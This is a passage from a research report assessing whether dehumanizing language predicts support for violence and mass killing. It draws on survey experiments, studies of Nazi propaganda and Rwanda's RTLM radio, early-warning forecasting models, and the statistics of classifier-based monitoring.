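Dehumanization predicted support for violence in every sample. It was a significantly better predictor than the other one in 69 percent of comparisons, and it was not significantly worse in any. This is much stronger evidence than the meta-analysis because the researchers fairly tested whether dislike could explain the results.

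Across the samples, 59 percent of those who answered the follow-up question said they had meant the rating literally. Excluding Ukrainians, the figure was about 54 percent. The literal option was to agree that "in some sense" they believed the group was truly less than human, so someone who meant only "morally worse than us" could also choose it. Even so, people who chose it supported violence more than people who called their rating a metaphor. The difference was 0.41 points on a seven-point scale, after accounting for how low they had placed the group and how much they disliked it.

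Three of the samples lost most of the people they recruited. Only 426 of 2,437 Palestinians, 485 of 2,823 Indian Muslims and 484 of 1,244 Indian Hindus remained. Those who stayed may differ from those who left, so these three results deserve less weight.

The table also shows why ranking countries by how much their people dehumanize others can be misleading. Ukrainians were far more likely than Russians to give the other side a low rating, although Russia had invaded Ukraine. Some Russians may have hidden their views in wartime, but the more likely explanation is that people dehumanize soldiers who are bombing them. Strong dehumanization can be a sign that a group has suffered violence as well as a sign that it is about to commit it.

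### Making enemies seem human again

Surveys can't show which attitude comes first. Making people dehumanize a real group would be unethical, so Landry and colleagues tried to reduce dehumanization instead. They randomly assigned 753 Americans either to a control group that saw nothing or to a group that read an article and watched a video about Russian soldiers who had disobeyed orders to advance or who spoke of their guilt at attacking peaceful people.

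Participants who saw the material dehumanized Russian soldiers less, by about half a standard deviation. They were also less willing to support Ukrainian war crimes against them, by 0.59 points on a seven-point scale. Because they also disliked the soldiers less on every measure, the researchers used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect on support for war crimes came through each attitude. The total effect was −.33 standard deviations, of which −.24 was attributed to reduced dehumanization, more than to any measure of dislike.

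This is the best causal evidence available, but it has weaknesses. An article about soldiers who refuse orders also gives readers a direct reason not to execute them, which is that they are less guilty. The researchers measured how immoral participants thought the soldiers were, but not how responsible. They also measured all the attitudes in one sitting, so they had to assume the order in which the attitudes changed. The control group was given no other article, so any sympathetic article about Russia might have had some effect. The groups were also uneven, with 341 people who saw the material and 412 who did not. If the researchers meant to split participants equally, a gap that large would occur by chance about once in a hundred times, so some people may have quit partway through the video.

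The experiment shows that a humanizing message can lower support for violence, but not that dehumanizing propaganda raises support in the same way. Enock and Over's results suggest that a slur works at least partly by making people think badly of a group's character. All of this research measured opinions, and most people who say in a survey that they would kill prisoners will never be in a position to do so.

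### What a detector would add

For a monitor, the dispute comes down to whether a dehumanization score improves predictions once it already has a hostility score. Statisticians measure this by the extra share of the variation that the second score explains:

Δ*R*² = (*r_D_* − *r_H_* × *r_DH_*)² / (1 − *r_DH_*²).

Here *r_D* and *r_H* are the correlations of the dehumanization and hostility scores with the outcome, and *r_DH* is their correlation with each other. Suppose *r_D* is .35 and *r_H* is .33, the figures for dehumanization and prejudice in the meta-analysis. Hostility alone then explains 10.9 percent of the variation in the outcome. Dehumanization adds 5.7 percentage points if the two scores correlate at .40, but only 2.1 if they correlate at .80.

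Measures of dislike and dehumanization probably overlap more when they come from text than when they come from questionnaires. A psychologist can ask separately how much someone hates a group and how human it seems, while a program has to infer both from the same insult. In the harder test by Saffari and colleagues, for example, Claude wrongly flagged about a third of the entries that were hateful but not dehumanizing, even in its best setting. Part of the advantage that Landry and colleagues found for dehumanization could therefore disappear when a classifier replaces the questionnaire.

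An experiment could find out. Researchers would write several versions of the same post about a real group, changing only a few words:

- "I don't want the northerners running this town"
- "I don't want those crooks the northerners running this town"
- "I don't want those rats the northerners running this town"
- "I don't want the northerners running this town; they don't feel things as we do"

A different group of readers would see each version and then say whether they would support forcing northerners from their homes, or worse. Beforehand, other people would rate the versions for hostility, to check that "crooks" and "rats" were equally insulting. If readers of the third version were no more willing to support violence than readers of the second, a good hostility detector would be enough to catch blatant slurs. The readers would have to come from the audience that real propagandists address,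 because Enock and Over's participants had no history with the parties they read about.

A hostility detector would give the fourth version a low score, but Rai and colleagues' results suggest that such language makes it easier to harm people for profit or convenience. A dehumanization detector may therefore be most useful where nobody sounds angry. To warn of violence that its perpetrators see as punishment, a monitor should also count accusations of crime, treason and conspiracy, which a search for animal words would miss.

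Landry and colleagues also asked people who had dehumanized a group to explain their ratings, then analyzed the answers with word lists and a language model. Those who had meant their ratings literally used more words about impurity and more often described the group as depraved by nature. This suggests that measures of moral disgust, such as the one Mendelsohn and colleagues used, are better than lists of animal names for detecting literal belief in texts. The analysis was exploratory, though, and people explaining themselves to a researcher may write differently from people addressing a crowd.

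## Did dehumanizing language rise before past atrocities?

Surveys and experiments suggest that people who dehumanize a group are more willing to approve of violence against it. Only the historical record can show whether dehumanizing language also gives early warning of mass killing. To be useful as a warning, it would have to increase early enough before the killing for someone to act, and increase less where no killing followed. Few researchers have tried to measure this, and most of the evidence comes from Nazi Germany and Rwanda, where mass killing did follow.

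### Words for minds in Nazi propaganda

The most direct test is a 2022 study of Nazi propaganda by Landry and colleagues. They used the German Propaganda Archive, an online collection of posters, speeches, pamphlets and articles in English translation. One of the researchers, who did not yet know the research question, extracted the passages about Jews, which totaled 57,011 words from 140 items published between November 1927 and April 1945. For each month with at least 100 words, the researchers calculated the percentage of words that the Mind Perception Dictionary lists as terms for agency or experience.

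They reasoned that if denying people's minds loosens the restraint against killing them, such terms should become rarer in the years before the Holocaust. They dated its start to July 1941, when German forces moved from limited shootings to the indiscriminate murder of Jewish civilians in Lithuania and Belarus. If mind denial matters little, there should be no consistent trend. To find out, they fitted an equation with a break at that date:

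*y* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*t* + *b*₂*E* + *b*₃*A* + error

Here *y* is the percentage of agency or experience terms in month *t*. *E* is 0 before July 1941 and 1 afterwards, and *A* counts the months since then. *b*₁ is the monthly trend before the killing, *b*₂ is the sudden change when it began, and *b*₃ is the change in the trend afterwards. As a control, the researchers ran the same analysis on 36,391 words that did not refer to Jews, taken from the same documents. The table gives the results in percentage points. An asterisk marks statistically significant results.

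| | Experience, text about Jews | Agency, text about Jews | Experience, other text | Agency, other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly trend before July 1941 | −0.004* | −0.002 | +0.01* | +0.01* |
| Change in level in July 1941 | +0.32 | +0.47* | −0.20 | +0.45* |
| Change in monthly trend afterwards | +0.009 | +0.01 | −0.02* | −0.02* |

Before the Holocaust, terms for experience became rarer in passages about Jews and more common in the rest of the same documents. Words for negative emotion showed no trend in the passages about Jews, so an angrier tone does not explain the decline in terms for experience. Words about health, purity and death became more common in those years, which fits the Nazis' habit of describing Jews as a disease.

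The fall is small, however. A drop of 0.004 points a month over 164 months is about two thirds of a percentage point, or six words in an average month of 983 words. In a month with only 100 words, a single word changes the percentage by more than that, yet the equation gives such a month the same weight as one with several thousand words. The archive also had too little text for 81 percent of the months before July 1941, compared with 44 percent of those after it, so the earlier trend is based on only 30 months. That trend had a *p*-value of .032. The researchers had planned two main tests, one for agency and one for experience, and the usual correction for two tests would have required .025. They call their results suggestive, which seems right.

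Landry and colleagues' other main finding is that terms for agency became more common once the killing had begun. Words such as "plans", "goal" and "evil" appeared more often in passages about Jews, as did "hatred", "sadistic" and "guilty", while "love" and "honor" became rarer. They interpret this as demonization, in which propagandists portray a group as capable and scheming but morally subhuman. They suggest that demonization may have helped executioners justify the killing, or reflected fear of Jews as the war turned against Germany.

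This interpretation fits Smith's point that the Nazis saw Jews as both intelligent and demonic. But the sudden increase in agency terms was almost as large in text that did not mention Jews, so much of it probably came from a general wartime interest in plans and intentions. The change specific to Jews came later, when agency terms rose in text about them and fell in the other text, but that rise was not quite significant (*p* = .064). The particular words used are better evidence of demonization than the number of agency terms.

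Demonization is a problem for an early warning system because a program that treated fewer mind words as a danger sign would have reported an improvement just as the mass shootings spread. The fall in experience terms would not have helped much either, since a slow decline over more than thirteen years does not indicate when to raise an alarm. The researchers also fitted their equation knowing when the Holocaust began, whereas an analyst in 1938 would have had no such date and even fewer months of text.

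Data from one country also cannot show whether the decline was unusual. Antisemitic writing from the same years in a country that did not organize a genocide might show the same trend, but nobody has used this method to check. The study therefore supports the claim that dehumanization can precede genocide, but it does not measure how often dehumanization occurs without genocide.

### How much killing did Rwanda's hate radio cause?

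The Rwandan station Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) began broadcasting in July 1993, nine months before the genocide. Hutu extremists ran it, and its presenters often called Tutsi *inyenzi*, or cockroaches. After the assassination of President Habyarimana on April 6, 1994, the extremists seized power and used RTLM to call for the extermination of the Tutsi. At least half a million people had died by July. An international tribunal later convicted the station's founders of inciting genocide.

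RTLM's supporters probably placed its transmitters where they expected a receptive audience, so simply comparing places with and without reception would be misleading. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) instead compares places where reception differs because Rwanda's hills block the signal. Two villages may be in the same commune, at the same altitude and the same distance from a transmitter, yet only one has reception because the other lies behind a ridge. If the ridge's position is unrelated to how much the villagers hate Tutsis, a difference in violence between the villages probably comes from the radio.

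Yanagizawa-Drott entered the transmitters' positions and power into software that predicts reception for every 90-meter square of the country, then calculated the share of each village that could receive RTLM. The measure of violence was the number of people whom local courts prosecuted for taking part in the genocide. In a simplified form, the equation for 1,065 villages was

log(*prosecutions*) = *β* × *share with reception* + *controls* + *commune*.

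The estimated *β* was about 0.5, so a village with full reception had about e^0.5, or 1.65, times as many prosecutions as a similar village with none. Reception differed by much less than this between most villages, and an increase of one standard deviation went with 12 to 13 percent more prosecutions. Reception of the government station Radio Rwanda, whose broadcasts were less extreme, had no significant effect, so radio reception alone does not explain the result.

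Militia violence was also higher in villages whose neighbors within 10 kilometers could hear RTLM. Adding this spillover to the direct effect, Yanagizawa-Drott attributed about 51,000 prosecuted perpetrators to the station, or 10 percent of the total. These included about 22,000, or 29 percent, of the 77,000 people prosecuted for organized violence, mostly by militias, but only about 29,000, or 7 percent, of the 432,000 ordinary civilians prosecuted for individual violence. Spillovers accounted for 16,000 of the 22,000.

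The number of people prosecuted is an imperfect measure of violence, but a survey of about 2,400 households also found that families in places with better reception had lost more children. Besides dehumanizing Tutsis, RTLM reported atrocities by Tutsi rebels, told listeners that the government would not punish killers, and warned Hutus that they would count as accomplices of the enemy if they refused to take part. The estimate covers the effect of all these messages together, so it does not show how many people dehumanizing words such as "cockroach" led to kill.

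Straus had already studied the question in several other ways in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, a shortened version of a 2007 article. He first compared four guesses at RTLM's range with when violence began in about two thirds of Rwanda's communes. None of the guesses matched the timing well. Violence started early in some mountainous areas where reception should have been poor, and late in some areas near the capital.

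Straus then counted inflammatory language, including calls to kill and the word *inyenzi*, in 34 translated broadcasts. The most virulent broadcasts came after mid-May, when most of the killing of Tutsi civilians was over. Finally, he drew on a 2002 survey of 210 convicted perpetrators, chosen at random in 15 prisons. About 85 percent of those who answered said the radio had not led them to take part, and none named it as their most important reason. Most said that local officials or groups of violent men had recruited them face to face. Straus concluded that RTLM had a marginal but real effect, mainly by coordinating local leaders and showing who held power.

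### Where the Rwandan studies conflict

The two researchers disagree about how far RTLM's signal reached. Straus relied on a technician's testimony that the station's transmitter on Mount Muhe, in the west, was weaker than its 100-watt transmitter in the capital, Kigali. Yanagizawa-Drott used figures from the government's broadcasting agency, which gave the Mount Muhe transmitter 1,000 watts. If the agency was right, RTLM reached far more of the countryside than Straus thought. The agency probably was right, because Yanagizawa-Drott's map of reception predicted where violence was higher, which a badly mistaken map would be unlikely to do. Straus also cites radio ownership of less than 10 percent, but the 1991 census put it at 34 percent on average in the communes that Yanagizawa-Drott studied, and 52 percent of the perpetrators Straus surveyed said they had owned a radio.

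They disagree less about how much the radio mattered. A tenth of participation is a large number of killers, but it leaves nine tenths to other causes, and about 15 percent of respondents in Straus's survey said that the radio had led them to take part. The spillovers also fit the interviews. A farmer recruited by a neighbor who had listened to RTLM would truthfully say that the radio was not his reason, but Yanagizawa-Drott's method would count his participation as an effect of the radio. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011), a blog post about an early version of the terrain study, noted that an average effect cannot disprove Straus's main claim that broadcasts mattered only within a broader context of violence. Straus kept his conclusion when he republished his article as a book chapter, *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence* (2019).

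In *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, published by the American free-speech organization FIRE, the critic Danning also questions how far RTLM's broadcasts caused listeners to take part. Danning argues that being able to receive a station is a poor stand-in for listening to it, unless researchers know the population's media habits well. This is a good reason not to interpret the estimate as the effect of listening on one person, but it is less damaging to the estimate of the station's total effect. If people without reception walked to a neighboring village to listen, the difference between the two villages would shrink, and some of the effect would appear as a spillover.

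The newest study, *How Radio Affects Violent Conflict* (Nyseth Nzitatira, Billing and Edgerton, 2024), partly contradicts both sides. It used new data on RTLM's coverage and what the researchers describe as more accurate measures of participation. Violence was more likely to begin immediately in areas with coverage, contrary to Straus's comparison of dates. But the researchers found no significant association between coverage and the number of people who took part, contrary to Yanagizawa-Drott. They suggest that broadcasts helped create the critical mass of people needed to start the violence in a given place. The nonsignificant result does not rule out a modest effect on participation, but the figure of 51,000 looks less certain.

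None of these studies shows that RTLM's language became more dehumanizing before April 1994, and the surviving transcripts are too sparse to settle the question. Of the 34 broadcasts Straus studied, nine were from before the genocide, four from its first month, and ten from later, while eleven had no date. The finding that the worst language came late therefore rests on comparing four broadcasts with ten, and Straus acknowledges that more virulent early broadcasts may have been lost. *Studying “Radio Machete”* (Richards, Baele and Coan, 2019), a review of research on the transcripts, found that another word-count study had covered only 55 of RTLM's 361 days on air. It also found that most researchers had worked from translations and paid little attention to Radio Rwanda. The output of a monitor trained on these transcripts would mostly reflect which tapes survived.

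Some broadcasts did give a specific warning. In and around Kigali, RTLM announced the names and locations of people who were then attacked, and the tribunal's judgment lists about ten cases. A listener could have tried to protect them, though probably with very little time. A program that scored the station's general tone would have missed the names, which were the most useful part of these broadcasts.

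### Seeing a group as lethal

Calling people "cockroaches" describes them as both less than human and something to exterminate. In *‘Toxification’ as a more precise early warning sign for genocide than dehumanization*, Neilsen (2015) treats the second idea as a separate concept, toxification, which means perceiving a group as lethal to one's own survival or society. The Human Rights Research Center's *Splitting Hairs to Prevent Genocide* (2022) treats toxification as a subset of dehumanization and explains that dehumanization makes killing a group seem permissible, whereas toxification makes it seem necessary. Hospital staff who refer to patients by room number are dehumanizing them without implying that anyone should kill them. "The northerners are oxen" could justify working them to exhaustion, while "The northerners are a tumor" suggests removing them.

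Owen (2021) makes a similar distinction in the Oxford doctoral thesis *'A Terrible War of Defence'*. Owen calls dehumanization "legitimising" when it weakens the restraint against violence, and "motivational" when it portrays a group as a monstrous or contaminating threat, so that attacking it looks like self-defense. Owen studied archives from Germany, Rwanda and Serbia and found much the same images in all three countries. Perpetrators described their victims as vermin and disease, rather than as mice or cattle, or as lions or bears.

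Toxification differs from the demonization that Landry and colleagues describe because it likens people to things without intentions, such as bacilli. Propagandists can combine the two, as the Nazi writer Hermann Esser did when he called Jews both parasites and swindlers. A program that counted words about minds would detect only "swindlers."

Owen also traced the history of these images. In 1886, 55 years before the Holocaust, the German writer Paul de Lagarde compared Jews to bacilli that should be exterminated. A Serbian poem from 1847 that called Muslim converts a plague was still widely taught in schools in the early 1990s. These images were available for generations without setting off genocide. According to Owen, they became dangerous when leaders applied them to a current conflict, real or imagined, such as the 1990 invasion of Rwanda by the Rwandan Patriotic Front, a Tutsi-led rebel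 army. Legitimizing dehumanization became more evident later, during the killing.

If Owen is right, a monitor should look less at whether an old metaphor exists than at who has started using it and about what. Counting readers would also mislead, because circulations were small. The Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* sold at most 700,000 copies a week, less than 1 percent of the German population. The Rwandan newspaper *Kangura*, which compared Tutsis to cockroaches in 1993, had a claimed circulation of 30,000, but a witness at the tribunal put it at 3,000 or less. In Bosnia, the Serb nationalist party's weekly *Javnost* sold 52,000 copies among about 1.4 million Serbs, which is nearly 4 percent, though Owen calls it less than 1 percent.

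Many more people saw or heard these messages than bought the papers. German towns posted *Der Stürmer* in public display cases, and Rwandans photocopied *Kangura* or read it aloud to people who could not read. Owen also found dehumanizing language in the diaries and private statements of politicians and officers who organized the killing. The language could be dangerous without persuading most people, because these few had the power to act on it. A score that gave every speaker equal weight would therefore understate the danger.

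The main weakness of toxification as a warning sign is its timing. If Neilsen's argument holds, toxifying language should surge before a genocide. In the Human Rights Research Center's article, Holly Scala reports finding no such surge in Rwanda in the months before April 1994. Toxifying language increased sharply in the summer, as the extremists were losing the war to the rebels. Scala argues that it helped to justify some of the deadliest days of the genocide. But by Straus's account most of the killing had taken place by mid-May, so a summer surge came too late to explain it. The same gaps in the transcripts may affect Scala's result, but that result does not support the claim that toxification comes early.

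These studies also don't show that toxification is a more precise warning sign than dehumanization. Neilsen illustrated the concept with two genocides, and Owen's main cases were places where mass killing occurred. A precise sign is rare where no mass killing follows, so researchers would need to look for toxification in places that stayed peaceful.

### Rhetoric without killing, and killing without rhetoric

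Owen includes some of these places in a chapter on smaller cases, which also covers genocides with little threatening rhetoric. The table combines them with the main cases.

| | Genocide or political mass killing | No genocide |
|---|---|---|
| Motivational dehumanization | Germany, Rwanda, the former Yugoslavia, Armenia, Cambodia, anti-communist killings during the Cold War | Anti-Muslim rhetoric in Canada, the United States and Britain; anti-African riots in Tel Aviv in 2012 |
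| Little or none | Native Americans in California, Aboriginal Australians | none examined |

The table shows that dehumanization of this kind is neither necessary nor sufficient for genocide, but it does not show how well it predicts genocide. Six of the eight places in the top row had mass killing, but Owen chose the cases to test an argument about genocide. In a random sample of countries with such rhetoric, the share with mass killing would almost certainly be much smaller. Most of the world in most years would fall in the empty cell, and estimating how often an alarm would be wrong also requires those cases.

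The California and Australia cases are a particular problem for toxification. Settlers may still have regarded the people they killed as inferior or unfeeling, which Owen would call legitimizing dehumanization. Rai and colleagues found that people are more willing to harm someone for gain when they see the victim as having less of a mind, and settlers had land to gain. A monitor that searched only for language about vermin and disease could miss this kind of violence. Leader Maynard's example of Allied bombing suggests that states can also kill large numbers of civilians without denying their humanity.

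A single country can also provide negative cases. In *On the Path to Genocide*, Mayersen recalls a 1962 warning about Rwanda by a commissioner named Rahnema, and asks why genocide came in 1994 and not in 1964, 1974 or 1984. Anti-Tutsi slurs had a long history in Rwandan politics, so an alarm based on their presence might have sounded through decades that ended without genocide, including some years of relative calm. Straus notes that even in 1994, one commune under government control, Giti, had no genocidal violence, although it had the same leaders as the rest of the country.

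The closest thing to a systematic comparison is Barbara Harff's 2003 study of many countries, which Yanagizawa-Drott summarizes. Harff found that conflicts were significantly more likely to turn into political mass killing where the ruling elite had made the persecution of certain groups its official ideology. This is good evidence that the ruling elite's beliefs matter. But an analyst can identify an official ideology from a government's policies and doctrine, without counting dehumanizing words, so Harff's result cannot show that such a count would have predicted mass killing.

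### Measuring the lead time

To find out how much notice language gives, a researcher would need to follow both language and violence over time. A common approach uses an equation like this:

*V*ₜ = *a* + *bV*ₜ₋₁ + *cL*ₜ₋ₖ + error

*V*ₜ is the amount of violence in month *t*, and *L*ₜ₋ₖ is the dehumanization score *k* months earlier. If *c* is reliably above zero when *k* is 3, then language from three months earlier helps predict violence, even after accounting for the previous month's violence.

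The term for last month's violence matters because violence tends to continue. Suppose a region has 0, 0, 5 and 20 killings over four months, and dehumanization scores of 1, 1, 4 and 6. The score rose in the third month, when the first five people died, and those deaths were already a warning. Without the term, the score would appear to predict the worst killing a month ahead. Scala's findings on Rwanda suggest that this confusion could be common, as does Chernenko's conclusion that dehumanizing language in Ukrainian Telegram channels was a reaction to events.

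Nobody appears to have tested whether dehumanizing language can predict a mass killing. Landry and colleagues' analysis comes closest, but it measures how language changed around a known date. Filling the gaps in their archive would not be enough to produce a forecast, because a model would be fitted to only one outbreak, the Holocaust. Many other things also changed in Germany before July 1941, including the start of the war.

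## How often would an alarm based on language be right?

Forecasters can't learn much from a single outbreak, so they pool decades of data from nearly every country. For mass killing, the best-known effort is the Early Warning Project, which the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum runs with Dartmouth College. It has ranked countries by risk every year since 2014. An alarm based on language would have to improve on that ranking and, like the ranking, would be hampered by how seldom mass killings begin.

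### How forecasters rank countries

The project counts an event as a mass killing if armed groups deliberately kill at least 1,000 civilians in their own country within a year because the victims belong to a particular group. It forecasts only new episodes. According to the Early Warning Project's *Methodology*, the forecasts come from a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of a country's characteristics into a probability *p* that a mass killing will begin there within two years:

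log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ

Each *x* is a characteristic and each *b* is its weight. With more than 30 characteristics and few mass killings to learn from, an ordinary regression would fit coincidences in the data. The project therefore uses an "elastic-net" regression, which shrinks the weights and sets some of them to zero. Estimated risk is higher for countries with large populations, high infant mortality, past mass killings, recent coup attempts or many battle deaths. These characteristics help predict mass killings but don't necessarily cause them.

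None of the predictors in the Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing*, which covers 2025–26, measures what people say about one another. The list includes freedom of discussion and government censorship, but these describe how freely people can speak. The project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024) names dangerous speech, meaning speech that makes its audience readier to commit or condone violence, as a possibly useful predictor that lacks suitable data. The data would have to cover almost every country, go back to at least 1960 and carry little risk of being biased by hindsight. The last condition is hard to meet, because anyone who now rates Rwandan broadcasts from 1993 knows what happened in 1994.

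The project used Harff's predictor, the ideology of the ruling elite, from 2014 to 2016, but it is not on the current list. In *A New Approach to Target Dehumanization*, the organization Beyond Conflict proposes filling the gap with regular national surveys of blatant dehumanization. Surveys would avoid the errors of text classifiers, but nobody can run them for past years, so forecasters would have to wait decades for enough data to test them as predictors.

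In 2020 the Early Warning Project checked how its model would have done since 1994, a period with 33 new mass killings. *Accuracy of Our Forecasting Model* reports that 21 of them, or 64 percent, began in countries on the model's list of the 30 at highest risk. The ROC-AUC was 0.85, so a country about to have a mass killing usually ranked above one that was not. But when the project treated every country with an estimated risk of 4 percent or more as high-risk, only about 5 percent of those warnings were right.

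This doesn't mean the model was wrong, because with a 4 percent risk, nothing happens 96 times in 100. In the 2025–26 assessment, India ranked fourth of 168 countries and had the highest risk of any country without an ongoing mass killing. The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities* reported that its estimated risk was 7.5 percent.

### What newspapers add

In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, Mueller and Rauh (2021) tested whether news coverage helps forecast armed conflict. They used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to sort the text of more than 4 million articles into 30 topics such as terror, trade and religion. For each country and month, they calculated each topic's share of the coverage.

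They then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of hundreds of decision trees, to predict whether a country at peace would have a conflict death in the following month. They gave it the topic shares, the country's conflict history (how long ago it last had a month with any deaths, with 50 and with 500), or both. The table gives the ROC-AUC for each version.

| Information used | All cases | No conflict deaths for ten years |
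|---|---|---|
| News topics | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Conflict history | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Across all cases, news did not improve forecasts based on conflict history, because almost 90 percent of outbreaks came within two years of the previous one. In countries with a decade of peace, conflict history predicted outbreaks hardly better than guessing, and the forecast depended entirely on the news. Adding data on political institutions, child mortality, wars in neighboring countries or the prices of 60 commodities did not reliably improve the forecast.

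The Early Warning Project found that 55 percent of the mass killings since 1994 began while another was under way in the same country, where the danger was already clear without a language signal. Measuring language about a target group might help more with the other 45 percent.

However, Mueller and Rauh measured which topics newspapers covered, not how they described people. Before outbreaks in long-peaceful countries, coverage of terror nearly doubled, while stories about trade, transport and the economy became rarer. A program that searched only for dehumanizing phrases would not detect the decline in trade stories.

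Croicu and von der Maase (2025), in *From Newswire to Nexus*, point out that topic shares discard most of what an article says. They trained language models on the wording of news reports to forecast whether fighting between particular armed groups would escalate, and these forecasts did better than those of models that used only conflict history. But they tested only the 25 pairs of opponents with the most news coverage, all of which were already in conflict. This is evidence that wording helps to predict the course of a war, but it doesn't show whether wording can predict the start of one, or whether dehumanizing words in particular help.

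Even the best news-based forecasts give many false alarms in peaceful countries. *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics* (Mueller, Rauh and Seimon, 2024) predicted whether a country would have an armed conflict within a year, counting any month with at least 0.5 deaths per million inhabitants. In countries with more than five years of peace, when the threshold was set to catch a fifth of the outbreaks, about 20 percent of the warnings were right. Mass killings are rarer than conflicts of this size, so warnings from an equally good forecast of mass killings would be right less often.

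### Nine wrong alarms for every right one

Suppose a language signal catches 80 percent of mass killings in the year before they begin and gives a false alarm in 10 percent of the countries where none begins. Nobody has measured either rate for a real signal, but these figures are generous, since the museum's list caught 64 percent of mass killings while flagging nearly a fifth of all countries.

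The Early Warning Project's 2024 report puts the onset rate at about 1.4 percent of countries a year. Among 168 countries, that is 2.35 new mass killings. The signal would catch 1.9 of them and give false alarms in 16.6 of the remaining countries, so about 10 percent of its alarms would be right. In general, if *s* is the share of mass killings caught, *f* the false alarm rate and *π* the onset rate, then

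share of alarms that are right = *sπ* / (*sπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)).

With a false alarm rate of 2 percent, 36 percent of alarms would be right. For half of them to be right, the false alarm rate would have to be about 1.1 percent, or fewer than two wrongly flagged countries a year.

The onset rate is uncertain. There were 33 mass killings in the 4,169 country-years of the museum's test, or 0.8 percent, and the Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Mass Killings 2019–2020* gave the rate as just over 1 percent. The 1.4 percent figure may be higher because it includes the surge at the end of the Cold War. The table shows how much this uncertainty matters.

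| Onset rate | Right alarms, 10% false alarm rate | Right alarms, 2% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% a year | 10% | 36% |
| 0.8% a year | 6% | 24% |

The rate could also rise again. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program reported in June 2026 that massacres in the Sudanese city of El Fasher had pushed one-sided violence in Africa to its highest level since 1994 (Akinwotu, 2026, *Conflicts around the globe hit highest levels since World War II*). But more killing in an existing war does not necessarily mean more new mass killings.

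A monitor that checked every month would do worse, because each check is another chance of a false alarm. If the monthly false alarm rate were 2 percent and the months were independent, about 22 percent of peaceful countries (1 − 0.98¹²), or 36 countries, would trigger at least one false alarm a year. At 10 percent a month, 72 percent would. Tracking several target groups in each country would make false alarms even more likely.

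The signal is more useful if an analyst combines it with what is already known about a country. If it appears before 80 percent of mass killings and in 10 percent of other cases, it multiplies the odds of a mass killing by eight. India's risk of 7.5 percent, or odds of 0.081, would rise to odds of 0.65, a probability of 39 percent. A country that started at 0.5 percent would reach only 4 percent. But hostile language is probably common in high-risk countries even when no killing follows. If the signal appeared in 30 percent of those cases, India's risk would rise only to 18 percent.

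Whether a 10 percent chance of conflict justifies action depends on how much prevention costs and how often it works. Mueller and Rauh assumed that a conflict costs $100 billion, that a month of prevention costs $1 billion and that prevention works a quarter of the time. Prevention would then save an average of $25 billion for each conflict that would otherwise occur, so it is worthwhile when the probability of conflict is above 4 percent. If prevention works only one time in twenty, the threshold is 20 percent.

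The language signal covers a whole year, though, and a year of prevention at that price would cost $12 billion. That would be worthwhile only if the alarm were right more than 48 percent of the time, and neither version of the signal is. Alarms that are usually wrong can justify cheap responses, such as sending analysts to investigate, but not a year of expensive intervention.

### When the trend line misleads

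Many warning schemes, including the United Nations Framework, look for a rise in hostile language. Because dehumanizing posts are rare, a classifier's mistakes can hide a real rise. For example, a classifier might catch 80 percent of dehumanizing posts and wrongly flag 5 percent of the rest. If 1 percent of posts are dehumanizing, it flags 5.75 percent of all posts (0.80 × 1 + 0.05 × 99). If the true share doubles to 2 percent, it flags 6.5 percent, an increase of only 13 percent.

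An analyst who knows the classifier's error rates can correct for them. With *m* for the measured share, *s* for the share of dehumanizing posts caught and *f* for the false positive rate, the true share is

(*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

For the two measurements above, this gives (5.75 − 5) / 75 = 1 percent and (6.5 − 5) / 75 = 2 percent.

The correction fails if the error rates change and the analyst doesn't notice. If the true share stays at 1 percent but the false positive rate rises from 5 to 6 percent, perhaps because people have started quoting a politician's insult in order to condemn it, the classifier flags 6.74 percent of posts. The old correction turns this into 2.3 percent, more than double the true share. If the false positive rate fell to 4 percent instead, the corrected share would be −0.3 percent, which is impossible. New code words can also hide a real increase. If the true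 share doubles to 2 percent but the classifier now catches only 60 percent of dehumanizing posts, the corrected share rises only to 1.5 percent.

Small errors in measuring the false positive rate matter too. If the classifier wrongly flags 50 of 1,000 harmless test posts, its estimated false positive rate is 5 percent, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points either way. The correction widens that margin to 1.8 points, so an estimated share of 1 percent could be anything from 0 to 2.8 percent. If the classifier's error rates stay the same, this error mostly cancels out when the analyst compares two months, so changes are easier to measure than levels.

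Such posts can be rare even in hostile places. *Online Domestic Extremism in Canada June November 2025* (2026), from ISD, a research organization that tracks extremism, classified 2.9 percent of 1.06 million posts from known extremist accounts as hate speech. A classifier with a 5 percent false positive rate would have flagged more posts than that even if none were hateful. With a rate of 2 percent, roughly two thirds of the flagged posts would be harmless. Hateful posts are presumably even rarer among ordinary users.

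### What moves the line without a change in attitudes

Even a perfect classifier could show a false trend if the mix of posts changed. ISD's *Online domestic extremism in Canada Dec to Feb 2026* (2026) identified 774 extremist accounts and channels and collected posts from 437 active ones, where the platforms' data access allowed it. About 396,000 posts came from X and 170,000 from Telegram. Suppose that 1 percent of the posts on X and 4 percent of those on Telegram were dehumanizing, for an average of 1.9 percent. If X then halved the number of posts researchers could collect, the average would rise to 2.4 percent although nobody had written anything different. Calculating a separate trend for each platform, or holding the platforms' shares constant, would remove this error, but the rate would still rise if moderate users left a platform.

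Platforms also differ in how quickly they deal with posts that users report. In INACH's *digiQ’s 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*, the median time for assessing illegal content was 41 days on Facebook and half an hour on TikTok, although nearly 80 percent of the reported content on TikTok stayed up. If a platform began removing posts faster, a monitor that collected posts a week after publication would record a fall in hatred. Collecting every post equally soon after publication would reduce the problem, but the monitor would still miss posts that platforms block before anyone sees them.

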